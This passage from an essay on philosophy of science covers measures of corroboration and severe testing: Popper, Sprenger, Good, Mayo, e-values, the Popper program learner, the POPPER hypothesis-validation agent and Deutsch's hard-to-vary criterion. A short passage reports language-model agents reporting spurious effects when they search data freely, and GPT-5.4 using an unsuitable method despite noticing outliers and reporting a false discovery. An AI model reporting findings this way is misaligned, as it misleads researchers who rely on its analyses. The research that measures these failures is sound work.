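This problem is less serious than it seems, because a bold theory can raise its score by passing further tests. The almanac that lists only the January weather in Greece and Australia has a prior of 1/4, the same as the probability of the evidence, because their content is identical. It scores 0.75, more than the tilt theory. Suppose we then check South Africa, where January is also warm, and the three observations have a joint probability of 1/8. The tilt theory's score rises to 0.85, while the almanac's stays at 0.75, the highest it can reach. This agrees with Popper's distinction between how far tests could corroborate a theory and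 how far they have done so. The problem remains for rivals that have passed exactly the same tests.

### Sprenger's two theorems

Sprenger wanted a measure of corroboration for a practical reason. In psychology and medicine, researchers usually test the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect. Textbooks tell them how to reject it but not how far a failure to reject it speaks in its favour. Popper's definition seemed to be what they needed, so Sprenger asked whether any formula could satisfy it, using much weaker conditions than Popper's:

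- Formality: the score depends only on p(e|h), p(e) and p(h).
- Weak law of likelihood: suppose two hypotheses exclude each other. If the evidence is at least as probable under one of them as under the other, and no more probable if that one is false than if the other is false, with a strict difference in at least one of these comparisons, that hypothesis scores higher.
- Screened-off evidence: adding a fact that has nothing to do with the hypothesis or the rest of the evidence leaves the score unchanged.
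- Irrelevant conjunctions: if a hypothesis implies the evidence, attaching a claim that has no bearing on the evidence doesn't raise the score.
- Informativity: there is at least one case in which two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, and more probable than it was before, and the one with the lower prior does as well as the other (the weak version) or better (the strong version).

The first theorem is that no measure satisfies formality, the weak law of likelihood and even weak informativity together. The two rivals with priors of 0.4 and 0.1 illustrate the proof. Formality makes a score depend only on the three probabilities, so if the bolder hypothesis, with the prior of 0.1, scores at least as well as its rival, it must still do so when the two exclude each other. The other possibilities then have a combined prior of 0.5, and they must give the evidence a probability of 0.1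 to make its overall probability 0.5. The evidence has a probability of 0.23 if the hypothesis with the prior of 0.4 is false, but 0.46 if the bolder one is false, because the better-supported rival can still explain it. The weak law of likelihood therefore requires the bolder hypothesis to score lower, which is a contradiction. Sprenger's algebra gives the same result for all permitted values.

The second theorem is that no measure satisfies formality, screened-off evidence, irrelevant conjunctions and strong informativity. Suppose a psychologist testing whether a high pitch helps people recognise voices also records which day each participant came in. Adding this irrelevant fact to the evidence multiplies p(e|h) and p(e) by the same number, and the score must not change. Only the ratio of the two can matter, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 must give the same score as 1 and 0.556. But if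 p(e|h) is 1, a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 could be the one with a prior of 0.4 plus an irrelevant claim with a probability of 1/4. By the condition on irrelevant conjunctions, it cannot then score higher. By formality, no other hypothesis with the same three probabilities can either, so strong informativity fails.

These conditions are hard to dismiss as a misreading of Popper, because Sprenger derives the two about irrelevant material, and part of the weak law of likelihood, from Popper's own list.

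Sprenger considers four responses: giving up one of the conditions, dividing corroboration into several concepts, no longer trying to measure it, and abandoning formality. Sprenger thinks giving up informativity would leave corroboration no different from ordinary evidential support, and prefers to abandon formality. However, the almanac is a reason to take the first option more seriously. If a bold theory's additional content is still untested, it is not obvious that this content should get any credit in a report on past tests.

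The argument against formality is that p(e) averages over every alternative to the hypothesis, including absurd ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 53 times in 100 tosses. If all biases are equally plausible, a fair coin makes this result 6.7 times as probable as an unknown bias does. If we consider only biases between 0.4 and 0.6, the factor drops to about 1.5, although the excluded biases are irrelevant to whether the coin is nearly fair. Sprenger suggests comparing the hypothesis with its best-performing alternative. If the alternatives are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the best is 0.6, and the fair coin makes the result 2.3 times as probable as that alternative does. If 0.53 is also on the list, it makes the result more probable than the fair coin does. Sprenger accepts that the score would depend on how we divide up the alternatives, so the procedure needs a list of rivals as an input.

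Sprenger's earlier paper *From Evidential Support to a Measure of Corroboration* (2014) derived two measures outside Popper's framework. But the paper with the theorems leaves the details of the new proposal to future work. Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann later returned to the problem in their book *Bayesian Philosophy of Science*.

### Good's weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed a simpler measure:

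W(h, e) = log₂ [p(e|h) / p(e|¬h)]

Here ¬h means that h is false, and using base 2 gives the answer in bits. Good called this the weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of the Bayes factor for h against ¬h. If two tests are independent both when h is true and when it is false, their weights add.

The prior doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects p(e|¬h) when p(e) is fixed. For the rivals with priors of 0.4 and 0.1, the weights are 1.95 and 0.98 bits, so the bolder one again scores lower, as the first theorem implies. Attaching the claim about swans reduces the weight of evidence for the tilt theory from 2.58 bits to 2.25. Good's measure therefore penalises the irrelevant claim without the extra term that Popper used to do this.

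The drawback is that we need the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. This probability is easy to calculate for the counters, but for a theory such as relativity it again depends on someone's list of rival theories.

### Laws with a probability of zero

Popper held that in an infinite universe every universal law has a logical probability of zero, whatever evidence we have. Rowbottom (2013) argues in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* that if this is so, Popper's formula is inapplicable. One difficulty is that p(e|h) is usually defined as the probability that e and h are both true divided by the probability of h, which is 0/0 if the law has zero probability.

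Popper knew that p(e|h) can't be defined by division when p(h) is 0, so he devised axioms that treat it as basic. If the evidence follows from the law, p(e|h) is then 1 even when p(h) is 0. Kuipers defends the general idea with a coin of unknown bias. Any exact value of the bias has probability zero, but a bias of exactly 0.7 still gives a definite probability to seven heads in ten tosses. This is a good answer to the division problem.

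Rowbottom adds that Popper's definition of testability by content has a similar problem. If p(h) is 0 for every law, then 1 − p(h) is 1 for every law, and they all have the same content. The last term of Popper's denominator is also 0. On the evidence from Greece and Australia, the tilt theory then scores 0.6 with or without the swans attached. The term Popper included to penalise irrelevant additions has no effect on universal laws, the theories he cared about most. In 1967 he suggested comparing the content of such laws by 1/(d + 1), where d is the theory's dimension. By his figures this gives 1/3 for straight lines and 1/6 for ellipses, but his formula for corroboration does not use this measure.

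Where the probabilities are not zero, someone still has to supply them. Popper conceded that logic alone cannot do this, because the answer depends on the scale we use. Suppose we know only that a square tile has sides between 1 and 2 metres long. The probability that the sides are shorter than 1.5 metres is 0.5 if all lengths are equally probable, but about 0.42 if all areas are equally probable.

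### Acting on the best-tested theory

Even with a perfect corroboration score, we would still have to decide how to use it. Popper advised anyone who has to act to act on the best-tested theory, without regarding it as reliable. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called this the crucial weakness of Popper's account. Salmon's *Rational Prediction* (1981) takes up what Popper called the pragmatic problem of induction, which is how to choose a theory as a basis for practical decisions. In a passage quoted in *Salmon on rational prediction* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2020), he argues that reports of observations refer to past events and "consequently they have no predictive content". If a corroboration score only summarises those reports, it gives us no reason to expect one future event rather than another.

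Suppose a traveller is packing for Australia next January. The tilt theory predicts warm weather. On a rival theory, the Earth's axis stays tilted until New Year's Eve and then swings upright, which would make January cooler than usual. Both theories imply everything anyone has observed so far. If both have a prior of zero, as Popper's view of laws suggests, his formula gives them the same score, so the advice to act on the best-tested theory doesn't tell the traveller what to pack.

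Popper would reject the rival, because by his definition a natural law holds at all times and places. But this is a rule about which theories science should consider, and it does not imply that next January will be like the last one. Popper acknowledged this. He shared the belief that the world has regularities, "without which practical action is hardly conceivable", but called it a metaphysical faith and declined to argue for it.

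One could reply that the traveller has to use some theory and that no other method offers anything better. This is a reason to avoid a theory that tests have refuted, such as the original Persephone myth, but not a reason to prefer the tilt theory to the version that changes on New Year's Eve. Salmon reports that Popper thought Salmon had understood him "fairly well" and endorsed a reply by the philosopher John Watkins, so the disagreement is probably not a misunderstanding.

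Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, accepts Popper's theory of knowledge but argues that Popper's advice about action is inconsistent with his solution to the problem of induction. Frederick also argues that falsificationism can solve the practical problem in the same negative way. A purely negative answer suits Popper's philosophy better, since he denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable. It also gives the corroboration score a smaller role, because a theory can be refuted without being scored.

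The corroboration score might still help researchers decide which theory to work on next, a decision that requires no assumption about the future. But Popper advised them to keep the unrefuted theory that can undergo the most severe tests, and to go on testing it. That choice depends on which theories have failed and how testable the others are, not on their scores. In a note added in 1972, he wrote that the best theory in this sense "need not always be the best tested theory".

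## Severe tests carried out step by step

Popper's formula gives a thousand black crows a score close to 1 because it uses only the probabilities of the hypothesis and the evidence. Those probabilities don't measure how hard anyone looked for a crow of another colour. The philosopher Deborah Mayo instead makes severity a property of the testing process. On Mayo's account, severity is the probability that the test would have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Data are evidence for the claim if they agree with it and this probability is very high.

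This condition separates two explanations of the seasons that likelihood could not separate. Whoever repaired the Persephone myth would have changed it to fit any weather reported from Australia. The repaired myth therefore could not have failed on that weather, and it passes with a severity of zero. The tilt theory could have failed, provided that nobody chose the tilt to fit Australia. The repaired myth can still pass a severe test later, for example if it predicts a warm January in South Africa and someone checks.

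### A hundred temperatures

*First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (Error Statistics, 2018), an excerpt from Mayo's book, works through a numerical case. After an accident at a water plant, the discharged water should average no more than about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and an average above 153 would be an emergency. Operators take 100 measurements at random times. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the mean has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The observed mean is 152 degrees.

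The severity of the claim "the true average is above 151" is the probability of getting a sample mean of 152 or less if the true average is exactly 151. This probability is higher for lower true averages, so 151 is the worst case. The observed mean of 152 is one standard error above 151, and 84% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the severity is 0.84.

| Claim about the true average | Observed mean, in standard errors above the limit | Severity |
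|---|---|---|
| above 150 | 2 | 0.98 |
| above 151 | 1 | 0.84 |
| above 152 | 0 | 0.50 |
| above 153 | −1 | 0.16 |

An ordinary significance test would only reject "150 or less". The table also shows that the data are good evidence for an average above 150 and poor evidence for an emergency. The same calculation prevents misreading negative results. If the observed mean had been 151, the test would not have rejected "150 or less", but that claim would have passed with a severity of only 0.16. The operators could have claimed an average of no more than 153, with a severity of 0.98.

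Severity depends on the probabilities of results that did not occur, so Sprenger's impossibility theorems don't apply to it. It also needs no prior. However, weaker claims always get higher scores, and the claim "above 100" scores almost exactly 1. Anyone who wants the boldest claim the data supports must first decide how much severity is enough.

One reader of the excerpt pointed out that the severity values equal the Bayesian posteriors of someone who considers every average equally plausible beforehand. Mayo answered that people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what they mean. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, support this view for the related idea of statistical confidence, which they consider Popperian because it describes the procedure and not the hypothesis. Another reader replaced the bell curve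 with a more sharply peaked distribution that has the same standard deviation. The best test would then reject "150 or less" at 151.5 instead of 152, so severity depends partly on the assumed distribution of the measurements. Mayo replied that the example was deliberately simple, and she treats such inferences as provisional until someone has checked the model.

### The Bayesian reply

van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that Mayo's calculation ignores the normal state of affairs. Suppose the water is normally at 100 degrees and the mean is again 152. The severity of "above 153" is still 0.16, although the plant obviously needs to act.

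They are right that something is missing, but the severity isn't wrong. A hundred measurements with a mean of 152 cannot distinguish 152 from 153, whatever is normal at the plant. The rival value has changed. If the only possibilities are 150 and 153, the law of likelihood favours 153 by about 4.5 to one, and if they are 100 and 153, by about 10⁵⁸⁷ to one. Mayo also leaves the decision about what to do to a separate calculation of losses.

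Their second objection is that a test is severe only relative to an alternative. One white swan is enough to favour "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it is very weak evidence on whether the share of white swans is 90% or below 80%.

In their own account, severity comes from choosing hypotheses that make specific and contrasting predictions. They imagine comparing two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis says that treatment A succeeds in less than half of patients and treatment B in more than half. A specific one puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each with a model that allows any rates, and suppose that exactly a quarter of the patients recover under A and three quarters under B:

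| Hypothesis | Patients per treatment | Bayes factor in its favour | Expected strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4 | 2.64 | 1.25 |
| Vague | 20 | 3.89 | 3.14 |
| Specific | 4 | 4.37 | 1.61 |
| Specific | 20 | 16.53 | 6.32 |

The last column gives the average absolute logarithm of the Bayes factor over the possible results. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 4, while the specific one covers 1% and can reach 100. The specific hypothesis gains more support with eight patients in all than the vague one does with forty.

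This restores the preference for bold claims that Mayo's score lacks, but it describes how good an experiment is before anyone runs it. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that once the data are collected, the Bayes factor does not depend on how the experimenters decided when to stop, which Mayo considers a serious fault.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Severity depends on the stopping rule because the rule affects what else could have happened. The figure of 0.98 assumes that the operators planned to take 100 measurements. If they had planned to continue until the mean was two standard errors above 150, they would have been certain to reach that point eventually, even with water at exactly 150, so the severity would have been zero.

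Statisticians can use e-values to control error rates even when people stop collecting data whenever they like. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money a gambler has after betting one dollar against the hypothesis at fair odds.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A gambler starts with $1 and before each toss bets 40% of the money on heads at even odds, so a head multiplies the money by 1.4 and a tail by 0.6. These average to 1, so the expected profit is zero if the coin is fair. If 70% of the tosses land heads, the gambler has $2.28 after ten tosses, $5.18 after twenty, $11.80 after thirty and $26.88 after forty. These amounts are also the likelihood ratios for a 70% chance of heads against a fair coin. We reject the hypothesis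 as soon as the money has grown by a factor of 1/α, where α is the error rate we accept. For α = 0.05 the factor is 20.

The gambler may stop at any time because no strategy beats a fair game on average. Suppose the coin is fair and the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. If the probability of ever reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, the gambler would end up with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So a test that rejects the hypothesis at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true one, even if the gambler checks the money after every toss. This result is Ville's inequality, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that it holds for arbitrary monitoring of the data.

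The rule also excludes the fated coin, which the law of likelihood favored over the fair coin by 1,024 to one. The gambler could have won that much only by betting everything on the right side of each toss before it happened.

### A program that learns from refuted programs

Two computer systems named after Popper carry out conjecture and refutation. The older one comes from inductive logic programming, in which a computer receives examples and basic definitions and must find logical rules that fit the examples. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, describe a system called Popper that repeatedly generates a candidate program, tests it, and uses any failure to rule out other candidates.

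The demonstration task is to find the last letter of a word. The correct examples pair "laura" with a and "penelope" with e, and the incorrect ones pair "emma" with m and "james" with e. The shortest of the nine candidate programs, "take the first letter", gets neither correct example. Adding conditions to a program can only make it accept less, so Popper discards two longer versions of this one without testing them. It also discards a program that combines this rule with a second one, because a useless rule only adds length.

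The next candidate, "take the second letter", happens to work for "laura" and "penelope" but wrongly gives m for "emma". Adding alternatives to a program can only make it accept more, so Popper also discards two programs that add alternatives to this one. The third candidate, "reverse the word and take the first letter", passes. Popper has tested three programs and eliminated five others by logic alone. The one remaining program is longer than the winner, so Popper can skip it.

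Cropper and Morel prove that if the list of candidates is finite and every candidate halts, Popper finds a shortest program that fits all the examples, if there is one. In a game where a player wins by pressing certain buttons out of 200, a version of Popper that discarded only the program it had just tested could learn rules with one button in a minute, while the full system learned rules with ten. An older system, Aleph, was faster when there were only 20 buttons and the rule involved nine or more of them.

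This meets every requirement of a decision procedure, but refutation only removes candidates, and the procedure then chooses among the survivors by length. Length depends on the vocabulary, as it did with grue, and here the user supplies "reverse". The 2020 version also could not handle errors in the data, so a single mislabelled example would have refuted the correct program. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) lists later variants that tolerate noise, and *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still calls Popper the state of the art.

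### An agent that designs its own tests

The other system, POPPER, handles hypotheses written in ordinary English. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built it from language models. One model proposes a test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data tables. Another checks that the test is relevant, and a third writes and runs the code. The result is a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme if there is no effect. POPPER converts it into an e-value with the formula

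e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The published figures fit κ = 1/2, for which e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 1 then halves the stake, and one of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, multiplies it by only 2.2.

POPPER tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which lowered the stake to 0.5. The second tested whether the genes are active in the same tissues and gave 0.0088, which raised the stake to 2.67. The third test failed to produce a p-value, and the fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047. The final stake was 30.78, which implies that the failed third test also halved the stake. With α set at 0.1, the threshold was 10, so POPPER rejected the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2.

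Karl Popper would have considered this backwards. The system tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, and if it succeeds, it labels the researcher's hypothesis validated. The hypothesis itself can never be refuted, because a failed test only leaves it unvalidated.

Huang and colleagues measured errors on hypotheses that they had made false by shuffling the data, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%. The three figures in each cell are for a benchmark of published findings from several fields and for two sets of hypotheses about genes:

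| Method | False positives (%) | True hypotheses validated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3, 8.2, 8.5 | 64, 58, 59 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4, 34.0, 30.0 | 61, 90, 72 |
| Pooling p-values by Fisher's method | 31.1, 26.4, 17.3 | 74, 80, 65 |
| General-purpose coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8, 0, 0 | 38, 1, 2 |

Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on one of the gene sets but took nearly ten times as long. The group was too small to detect a modest difference. The error rate also depends on the model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives on that set rose to 78%.

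False hypotheses made by shuffling are also easy cases, because shuffling removes every association in the data. In a real database, two genes may be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other. A correlation test would then count against "no regulation" even though that claim is true. The mathematical guarantee assumes that this doesn't happen.

Work from 2026 confirms that it matters whether an analysis is fixed before the data are seen. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) gave eleven language models data from experiments with no effect and let them revise their analysis over ten rounds. The models reported an effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments when they could search the complete data, compared with an expected 5%, and in 5.4–7.9% when they had to fix each round's analysis before seeing that round's data. *Fisher-R1* (2026)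 introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real data and gives an example in which GPT-5.4 noticed outliers, used an unsuitable method anyway and reported a false discovery. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that attempts at falsification become the standard for claims that AI agents help to produce, but notes that POPPER has so far worked only on existing databases.

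### Settling a question eventually

An e-value test can stop with a wrong verdict, though rarely. Another kind of procedure never announces a final verdict but keeps updating its answer, and is wrong only finitely many times. In 1973 Thomas Cover showed how to do this when testing whether the true mean of a random quantity is a rational number. We list all rational numbers in some order. As data arrive, we find the first number on the list that is close enough to the observed mean, using a stricter standard of closeness as the data grow. If that number is too far down the list for the amount of data, we answer that the true mean is irrational. With probability one, this rule eventually settles on the right answer for every rational mean and almost every irrational one.

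Leshem (2026) proves in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that a computer can settle a further question about the fraction this way exactly when a program given the fraction can reach the answer by guessing and revising its guess finitely many times. The proof combines such a program with Cover's rule to show that the program is sufficient. It then shows that the program is necessary by feeding the test one fraction repeated endlessly and using the test's successive verdicts as the program's guesses.

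Suppose we match each fraction with a computer program and ask whether the average is a fraction whose program eventually halts. No computer can decide in general whether a program halts, but a computer can answer "no" until the program halts and "yes" from then on, so a test exists. If we ask instead whether the matching program halts on every possible input, no method of guessing and revising works, and no computable test does either.

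Leshem reads the theorem as a limit on the Popperian hope that science converges on the truth. Even where convergence is possible, nobody can tell when it has happened. If 1/2 comes early in the list, a coin with a 0.501 probability of heads would pass as exactly fair for roughly the first million tosses. The theorem also covers only averages of repeated measurements, and few explanations are claims about such averages.

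### Which assumption to blame

To apply any of these procedures, we need to know which claim a failed test counts against. Duhem argued that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, so a failed prediction does not show which of these claims is false. W. V. Quine extended the point to our beliefs as a whole, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

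Bayesians use prior probabilities to decide which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Suppose that before Uranus was found to deviate from its predicted orbit, an astronomer gave Newton's mechanics a probability of 0.9 and the assumption that there are only seven planets a probability of 0.6, independently. The observed orbit shows that they can't both be true. If the orbit is equally probable in the other three cases (only one of them is true, or neither is), the probability of Newton's mechanics falls only to 0.78, while that of seven planets falls to 0.13. The astronomer should therefore look for another planet.

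Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that Popper's followers can do as well as Bayesians without using priors, because auxiliary hypotheses also have degrees of corroboration. By 1846, Newton's mechanics had survived many severe tests and the assumption of seven planets had not, so the assumption was the one to give up. But the same reasoning led astronomers to blame a missing planet for Mercury's orbit, when Newton's theory was wrong. This doesn't refute Rowbottom's claim, since a Bayesian astronomer would have made the same mistake. In both cases the answer came from testing the suspected assumption separately, by looking for the planet.

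Someone has to decide in advance what to blame when a program's test fails. *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) extends Popper, Cropper and Morel's system, to find which part of a failed program caused the failure. This works because the system assumes that the examples and basic definitions are correct. *World2Rules* (2026), which uses Popper to learn aviation safety rules, instead attributes failure to the data and discards any batch for which Popper finds no rule. In Huang and colleagues' POPPER, a different system, a relevance check is meant to ensure that a failed prediction bears on the hypothesis. The check rated 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters accepted 77%.

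### Timid bets

Popper also required that attempts to refute a theory be sincere. Procedures can partly enforce this by making people fix the test before they see the data. But the error guarantee covers only rejections, whereas corroboration depends on survival, and a hypothesis can survive because nobody tried properly to refute it.

Suppose a gambler wants the fair-coin hypothesis to survive and bets only 2% of the money on heads each time. After 28 heads in 40 tosses, this gambler has $1.37, compared with the first gambler's $26.88. The bets were fair and were placed before the tosses, so they follow the rules of the procedure. A rule requiring the best possible bet would also have to specify a rival hypothesis, because the best bet depends on the rival.

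Even a sincere gambler has to think of the right bet. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, a gambler who starts with a dollar and bets 40% of their money on heads every time has about three cents left after 40 tosses, and never comes near rejecting the hypothesis that the tosses are fair and independent. A gambler who thought to bet on alternation would reject it within a few tosses.

Asking a language model to design the test helps only as far as the model is good at designing tests. Ineffective test design accounted for 28% of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed in POPPER. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports that small models acting as Popperian judges of their own code chose no better than random selection. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that an agent often can't identify which experiment would separate its hypothesis from the rivals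 until people have given it much of the design.

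## Hard to vary: scoring an explanation against its variants

Tests take time and money, so someone has to decide which theories to test. Deutsch observes that scientists never test the overwhelming majority of theories that fit the existing evidence, because they reject them beforehand as bad explanations. One such theory is that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. A trial would be easy to run, but *Book Review*, an online discussion of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, points out that the hypothesis doesn't explain how grass could cure a cold. Changing the dose to two kilograms would make the hypothesis no worse.

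Deutsch's criterion generalises this complaint by requiring that a good explanation be hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. The tilt theory of the seasons meets it because its parts depend on one another. If the Earth's axis swung round during the year so that the north always leaned towards the Sun, the north would have a permanent summer. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, traces the constraint to two sources. The geometrical deductions leave only a few free choices, such as the angle, and the theory must agree with established knowledge. The Persephone myth has no similar constraints. Habaraduwa (2024) notes in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* that any other deity or a different bargain with Hades would explain the seasons equally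 well.

In 2016 Deutsch had to say when an explanation is bad, as part of an argument that experiments can test the version of quantum theory in which every possible result of a measurement occurs. An explanation is bad, or worse than a rival or variant, to the extent that

- it seems not to account for its explicandum,
- it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or
- someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

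Deutsch adds that "we shall not need precise criteria here". That is fair, because the paper uses the three marks only to say when an experimental result makes a theory problematic, but a procedure for choosing between explanations needs more precise criteria.

Applied to the seasons, with what we know today, the marks give these verdicts:

| Explanation | Fails to account for the seasons | Conflicts with good explanations | Easily adapted |
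|---|---|---|---|
| Persephone myth | yes | yes | yes |
| Repaired myth | no | yes | yes |
| Catch-all | yes | yes | yes |
| Almanac | yes | no | yes |
| Axis tilt plus the sun god's pleasure | no | yes | no |
| Axis tilt | no | no | no |

Only the tilt theory has none of the marks, which is the result Deutsch wants. A Greek in 500 BC would have filled in the table differently. The myth accounted for every winter the Greeks knew of and conflicted with no good explanation, so its only fault was that it was easy to adapt. Deutsch accepts that how good an explanation is depends on what else people know at the time, even though its truth does not.

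The table also depends on someone's judgement of what "seems" to conflict and what counts as "easily". And the marks do not quite match the criterion in the book. Instead of the sun god's pleasure, we could add to the tilt theory an irrelevant claim that conflicts with nothing, such as that an unseen comet once passed over Athens. The padded theory would have none of the three marks, yet we could change the comet freely without affecting the explanation of the seasons.

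Elton calls how much we can change a theory without changing its predictions its internal variability, and the comet explanation has plenty of it. He calls how much we must change a theory to fit new data its external variability. Deutsch objects to the myth on both grounds, because we can replace the gods without changing the predictions and can also change the predictions to suit any weather.

### Testable, short and still easy to vary

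The hard-to-vary criterion differs from falsifiability, since the myth is easy to vary but still falsifiable, and Australia's weather refutes it. Popper's ranking by how much a theory forbids also puts the tilt theory above the myth, but a theory can become more falsifiable without becoming harder to vary. If we add to the grass hypothesis that the cure takes exactly three hours, it forbids more and so is more falsifiable. It is no harder to vary, because nothing in it explains why the cure takes three hours and not four.

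Whether the criterion differs from simplicity is less clear. Many Bayesians would reply to Deutsch that "Demeter did it", his example of a simple explanation that is easy to vary, isn't simple. To predict any particular weather, it would have to include a description of that weather, making it as long as the data. They would add that his criterion amounts to simplicity, because an explanation in which every part plays a role has no redundant parts, which is what people usually mean by a simple explanation.

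The reply succeeds against the catch-all theory that the gods make whatever weather they please. It fails against the repaired myth, which needs only one extra clause to send the warmth south, and whose believers could say that Demeter follows the astronomers' formula. The reply also fails to distinguish removing parts of an explanation from replacing them. Simplicity concerns only what we can remove, while the hard-to-vary criterion also concerns what we can replace. A myth stripped to its essentials still needs a grieving goddess to cause winter, but any other goddess could take her place.

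In *David Deutsch*, a forum thread about Deutsch's criterion, one participant concludes that "hard to vary" just means "lacking unnecessary details". Another answers with two counterexamples, "Everyone just acts in his own interest" and "Everyone is really an altruist". Both are short and have no unnecessary details, but either can be made to fit anything people do. Under the first, giving money away can be explained by the pleasure of giving, and under the second, hoarding it can be explained by concern for one's heirs.

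Elton compares the criterion with overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable parameters tends to match chance features of its data and then predict badly. Such a model can take many forms, so it is easy to vary. But the theory of overfitting, like the learning theory that Aaronson criticised, covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones, while Deutsch is interested in a theory's success in unfamiliar situations, which he calls reach. More data can also fix overfitting without making the model harder to vary.

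Elton finds Occam's razor a closer match, at least when it counts free parameters, because we can adjust each one. Elton also reports the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that the razor works against reach. The simplest model that does well on its training data contains only the information needed for that data, and new situations may require other information.

### A local maximum

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the criterion into a formula. They treat an explanation E as a string of symbols and allow four kinds of edit: inserting a symbol, deleting one, substituting one for another, and transposing two. Each explanation gets the score

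hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data, and k(E) is some measure of its complexity. E is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of hv, meaning no explanation within a few edits of it has a higher score. The idea is that any small change to a good explanation makes it worse.

If we take the logarithm to base 2 and measure k in bits, hv is the negative of the two-part description length, so the explanation with the highest score overall is the one that minimum description length selects. The objection that hard to vary is simplicity renamed is therefore largely right about this formula. The formula adds the restriction to nearby explanations.

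The formula also measures something different from what Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. They say that an explanation is hard to vary if we cannot easily modify it to account for incoming data that contradict it, and that a modification should reduce its success with new observations. But Acc(E) refers only to the data in hand, so the formula measures what Elton calls internal variability, while their description concerns external variability.

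They do not calculate hv for any actual explanation. They grade methods for explaining neural networks on a three-level rubric, and the highest grade goes to methods that check whether small changes to an explanation make it perform much worse. The complete record of a network's computation, for example, is perfectly accurate, but they judge that it is not hard to vary, because slightly changing one of the network's internal numbers usually doesn't affect the network's performance.

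### Swapping, renaming and deleting

We can apply the formula to three short texts. Suppose the evidence is that winter and summer alternate in both Greece and Australia, and that the two places have opposite seasons. Each text gives this evidence a probability of 1, so log Acc is 0 and the score depends only on complexity. If we treat each word as one symbol from a vocabulary of about a thousand, each word takes about 10 bits.

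| Text | Words | hv |
|---|---|---|
| Because the Earth's axis is tilted, winter alternates with summer, oppositely in the south. | 14 | −140 |
| Because Demeter grieves, winter alternates with summer, oppositely in the south. | 11 | −110 |
| Winter alternates with summer, oppositely in the south. | 8 | −80 |

Critics of the myth who follow Deutsch always mention that one goddess could replace another. Replacing Demeter with Artemis leaves the text's length and predictions unchanged, so the score stays the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say whether a local maximum may tie with its neighbours. If it may, the swap does not count against the myth, even though it is the textbook example of an easy variation. If we measured complexity in letters, the myth would no longer be a local maximum, but only because the goddess Eos has a shorter name than Demeter.

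If ties are not allowed, the swap disqualifies the myth, as it should. But replacing "tilted" with "slanted" then disqualifies the tilt theory, and so does exchanging "winter" and "summer". Almost every explanation in ordinary language contains a word with a synonym of equal length, and mathematical theories contain symbols we can rename, so hardly any explanation can be a strict maximum.

Deletions cause a different problem. Removing the word "because" from either explanation raises its score by 10 bits, since the word doesn't affect the predictions. So neither text is at a local maximum, and the edit that raises the score removes the word that makes the text an explanation. Removing the whole clause leaves only the statement that the seasons alternate, which has the highest score of the three.

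Prohibiting deletions would prevent the score from counting the sun god's pleasure against a theory that includes it. Limiting how many words an edit may remove does not help either, because "and the sun god enjoys the view" has seven words and "because the Earth's axis is tilted" has six, so any limit that lets us delete the idle clause also lets us delete the explanation. The definition also does not say how many edits count as a few, and the result depends on that number. If no edits are allowed, every explanation is at a maximum, and if any number is allowed, only the shortest total description is.

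A defender could object that these texts treat the tilt theory unfairly. Astronomers don't state the seasons separately but deduce them from the tilt and what they know about orbits and sunlight. Given that knowledge, the four words "Earth's axis is tilted" are enough, and they score −40, which beats the bare statement. If we delete "tilted" or replace it with "upright", we can no longer deduce the seasons. The definition now works as intended, and the advantage over the bare statement would be larger with richer evidence, such as daily temperatures from many latitudes.

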